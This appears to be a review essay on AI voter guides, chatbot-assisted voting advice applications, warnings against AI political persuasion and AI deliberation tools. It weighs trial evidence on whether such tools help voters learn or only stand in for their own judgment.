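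Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. A preregistered experiment tested the guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. Guide users rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party, and they chose candidates who matched their policy views more closely.

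The closer match is the most useful of these results because it concerns the quality of the choice. But as with voting advice applications, a closer match does not mean that voters have become better at comparing candidates, and ratings and intentions do not measure that ability either. High trust also has a drawback if it makes users less likely to check an answer.

The research team includes a director at Ballotpedia, so an independent replication would be valuable. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a report on the same trial, also stresses the need for independent evaluation. The team plans to test VoteMate, an assistant that works alongside a voter's actual ballot, including whether it gives people the knowledge they need to decide.

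In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) tested people again after taking the tool away. In October 2024 they assigned each of 1,463 California voters to one of three ballot measures, including Proposition 33. Half used BallotBot, a chatbot that drew only on the official voter guide, and half read the digital guide itself. With their source still open, everyone then answered five questions, such as what share of Californians live in communities that already have rent control.

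On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, BallotBot users got 89 percent right, compared with 76 percent for readers of the guide. They were also about half as likely to be sure of a wrong answer, but they gave about half as many wrong answers, so this does not show that they had become better at knowing when to doubt. About a third of the messages to BallotBot were pasted-in quiz questions, which is closer to looking something up than to learning it. Because its sources were restricted, BallotBot had no answer to about 11 percent of messages.

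A week later, participants answered three questions from the same pool without either source. Both groups got about 66 percent right, differing by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Participants also explained how they intended to vote, and GPT-4 scored their reasoning from 1 to 10. BallotBot users scored 0.17 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

This trial is the best evidence so far that a grounded chatbot leaves voters knowing about as much as an official guide does. It does not show whether using either one weakens a skill, because every participant had an aid in the first session and the later quiz covered the same ballot measure.

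People could also return to their source between the two sessions. Those who went back to BallotBot answered more factual questions correctly than other BallotBot users, while those who went back to the guide gave better reasons for their vote than other guide readers. Ash and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may help people learn facts without helping them build an argument. But people chose whether to return, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't.

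### Chat inside a voting advice application

Users of voting advice applications (VAAs) have trouble understanding about one statement in five, yet they search the web for help in only 1.4 percent of these cases, according to research reviewed in *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022). Kamoen and Liebrecht therefore added a chatbot that explained difficult terms and the current state of the law. In an experiment with 229 people, those with the chatbot felt better informed and answered more factual questions correctly than those who used an ordinary VAA.

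The two versions had different layouts, which may have contributed to the result. Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026), in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, removed this difference and tested 93 university students during the 2023 Dutch election campaign. With the chatbot, students gave fewer neutral or "no opinion" answers and again felt better informed, but they did no better on factual questions. A second trial, with 144 people from more varied backgrounds, produced largely the same results. Each group had only about 50 to 70 people, too few to reliably detect a gain smaller than roughly half a standard deviation, so the chatbot may have taught people a little.

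In a third trial, the researchers compared the chatbot with ordinary buttons that opened the same kind of information. The 159 participants asked for information more often with the buttons and rated the two tools about equally. Easy access to explanations may matter more to VAA users than being able to chat about them. The trial in Flanders also suggests this, since its youth version had explanations and arguments but no chatbot.

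These chatbots gave answers that the researchers had written in advance. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, built a prototype on GPT-4o that could discuss any election question and then take users through a series of policy statements. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 people in Germany used it for about ten minutes each. Many found it informative, and some described thinking harder about their views. But the study had no comparison group, and its evidence of learning was self-reported. In the Dutch trials, people who felt better informed did not necessarily know more.

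A later chatbot drew on official party documents to answer young adults' questions. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports improved knowledge in its three experiments, with weaker effects on evaluations of the parties and vote preferences. These results would suit a designer who wants to inform voters without moving them toward a party, although judging a party takes more than knowing its positions.

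### Warnings about persuasion

The simplest design is a warning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade people and may present information selectively. The participants, 3,208 Americans across two studies, then talked to a model that tried to change their political opinions. In the first study, GPT-4.1 argued with 1,992 people about housing policy, including whether to allow denser housing in their neighborhood. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics with each of 1,216 people.

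Pooled across the studies, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60 percent), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some people in the second study also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI.

The models usually argued against a person's starting position, so some of the movement may have been ordinary drift toward the middle of the scale. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because both groups would have drifted. If the warning did not affect this drift, it may have reduced actual persuasion by more than half.

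A voter needs to resist bad arguments while remaining open to good ones, but Orchinik and Rand measured how far people's views moved, not whether people had good reason to change them. It is also unclear whether a warning would still work after someone had seen it 50 times.

### Tools for groups

Voters also practise political judgment by talking to people who disagree with them. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment that paired 1,574 supporters and opponents of gun regulation for online chats. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to rephrase a message, such as restating the other person's point or making the wording more polite. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. The conversations improved, especially for the person whose partner had the assistant, and the suggestions did not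 change people's policy views. The researchers did not test whether users still wrote more considerately once the suggestions stopped.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, takes over more of the work by drafting a group's shared statement. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts a statement intended to win support from all of them. The members criticise the draft, and the model revises it. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together. However, these results concern agreement and don't show whether any member could have written such a statement alone.

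Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a July paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, address this problem directly. They name seven "deliberative muscles", or civic skills that grow with practice and weaken without it:

- self-reflection
- reasoning
- dialogue
- vulnerability, which includes tolerating conflict
- collaboration
- imagination
- facilitation

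For each skill, they list uses of AI that replace it and uses that strengthen it. An AI that weighs competing views for citizens replaces reasoning, while one that turns a dense briefing into a podcast can support it. They also count a tool as a replacement if it generates consensus without people meeting. By that standard, the Habermas Machine lets people practise stating and criticising views but does much of the work of finding a compromise. If the renter and a landlord wrote the statement themselves, each would have to work out what the other could accept.

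The list is based on argument and experience rather than trials, and the paper leaves measuring these skills to future work. Chwalisz and colleagues count tools that soften harsh language among the replacements, but the politer messages in Argyle and colleagues' study made people feel better understood. Both could be right if a tool improves the current conversation without making its user better at the next one.

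Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that summaries tend to smooth over disagreements and lose uncommon views. In his hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighborhood, and the summary groups them under "community impact" or drops them. Citizens who read only the summary would not learn of the objection.

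### What the political trials tested

Few of these designs have faced both a political task and a test of what users know or can do afterwards without help.

| Design | Political task? | Unaided test afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on reliance | No, fractions | Yes, new problems minutes later |
| Asking before telling (Arthos) | Yes | A quiz right after the conversation, on questions the chatbot had in advance |
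| Ballotpedia-based voter guide | Yes | No, the reported outcomes were ratings, attitudes and choices |
| BallotBot | Yes | Yes, facts about the same measure a week later |
| Scripted chat in a VAA | Yes | Factual questions right after use |
| Warnings | Yes | No, opinions only |
| Rephrasing help and the Habermas Machine | Yes | No, ratings and opinions only |

The political tests mostly covered facts about the issues people had just studied. Maier and colleagues tested whether people could solve new problems, but only with fractions. Researchers have not yet given voters feedback on their reliance on an assistant over several ballot measures and then asked them to judge an unfamiliar measure alone.

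Such a trial would not need to be much larger than the existing ones. The gain from feedback with fractions was about 0.17 standard deviations, and detecting a gain of that size takes about 550 people per group by the 16/*d*² rule of thumb. BallotBot's trial still had more than 570 in each group a week later. But feedback might work less well for politics, which has no answer key, and the groups would then have to be larger.

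### Objections to making users work

Withholding answers can be hardest on the people who most need help. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it discouraged less proficient learners and made them more dependent on the system. The least interested voters in the German audit had the most to gain from a recommendation, and they might give up if asked a series of questions instead. Feedback avoids this problem because people can still get the answer. In the fractions trial, less confident people asked for full answers more often, but there was no sign that feedback helped them less.

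People can also switch to an assistant that just answers. Students already find ways around such restrictions, and voters have several free assistants available. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes voters using AI tools as an alternative to news coverage and voter guides, so many presumably want to save time. Specialized civic tools may struggle to keep users even when they don't demand extra effort. Only about 14 percent of BallotBot's users opened it again in the following week, although the researchers had sent everyone a reminder with a link.

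This is a good reason to build such features into the assistants people already use. Maier and colleagues suggest showing feedback by default instead of requiring people to turn on a learning mode. But companies have little commercial reason to do so. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that users may prefer validation to challenge and simplicity to nuance, so a design that improves deliberation can make customers less satisfied.

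Companies might lose little business by designing assistants that keep users thinking. In the fractions trial, people who received feedback were about as likely to use the assistant at least once as people who didn't, though they sought help on 13 percent fewer problems. Companies already offer study modes, but mainly to students, who put up with the questions because they have exams to pass. A company that made voters work harder might lose them to competitors, unless those competitors did the same or a regulator required it.

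Finally, a prompt to reflect can steer a voter. Asking the renter first how much she worries about rent may lead her toward a yes, while asking first about the housing shortage may lead her toward a no. Kamoen and colleagues always gave as many arguments for as against, so that the number would not sway anyone. This is sensible, but it can make a weakly supported position look as strong as a well-supported one. Reflection can also harden a view. Zhu and colleagues found that their chatbot prompted some people to find reasons for what they already believed.

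Designers could check for steering by randomizing the order of the questions. If renters voted yes more often when the assistant asked about rents first than when it asked about construction first, the questions would be influencing their votes as well as encouraging them to think.
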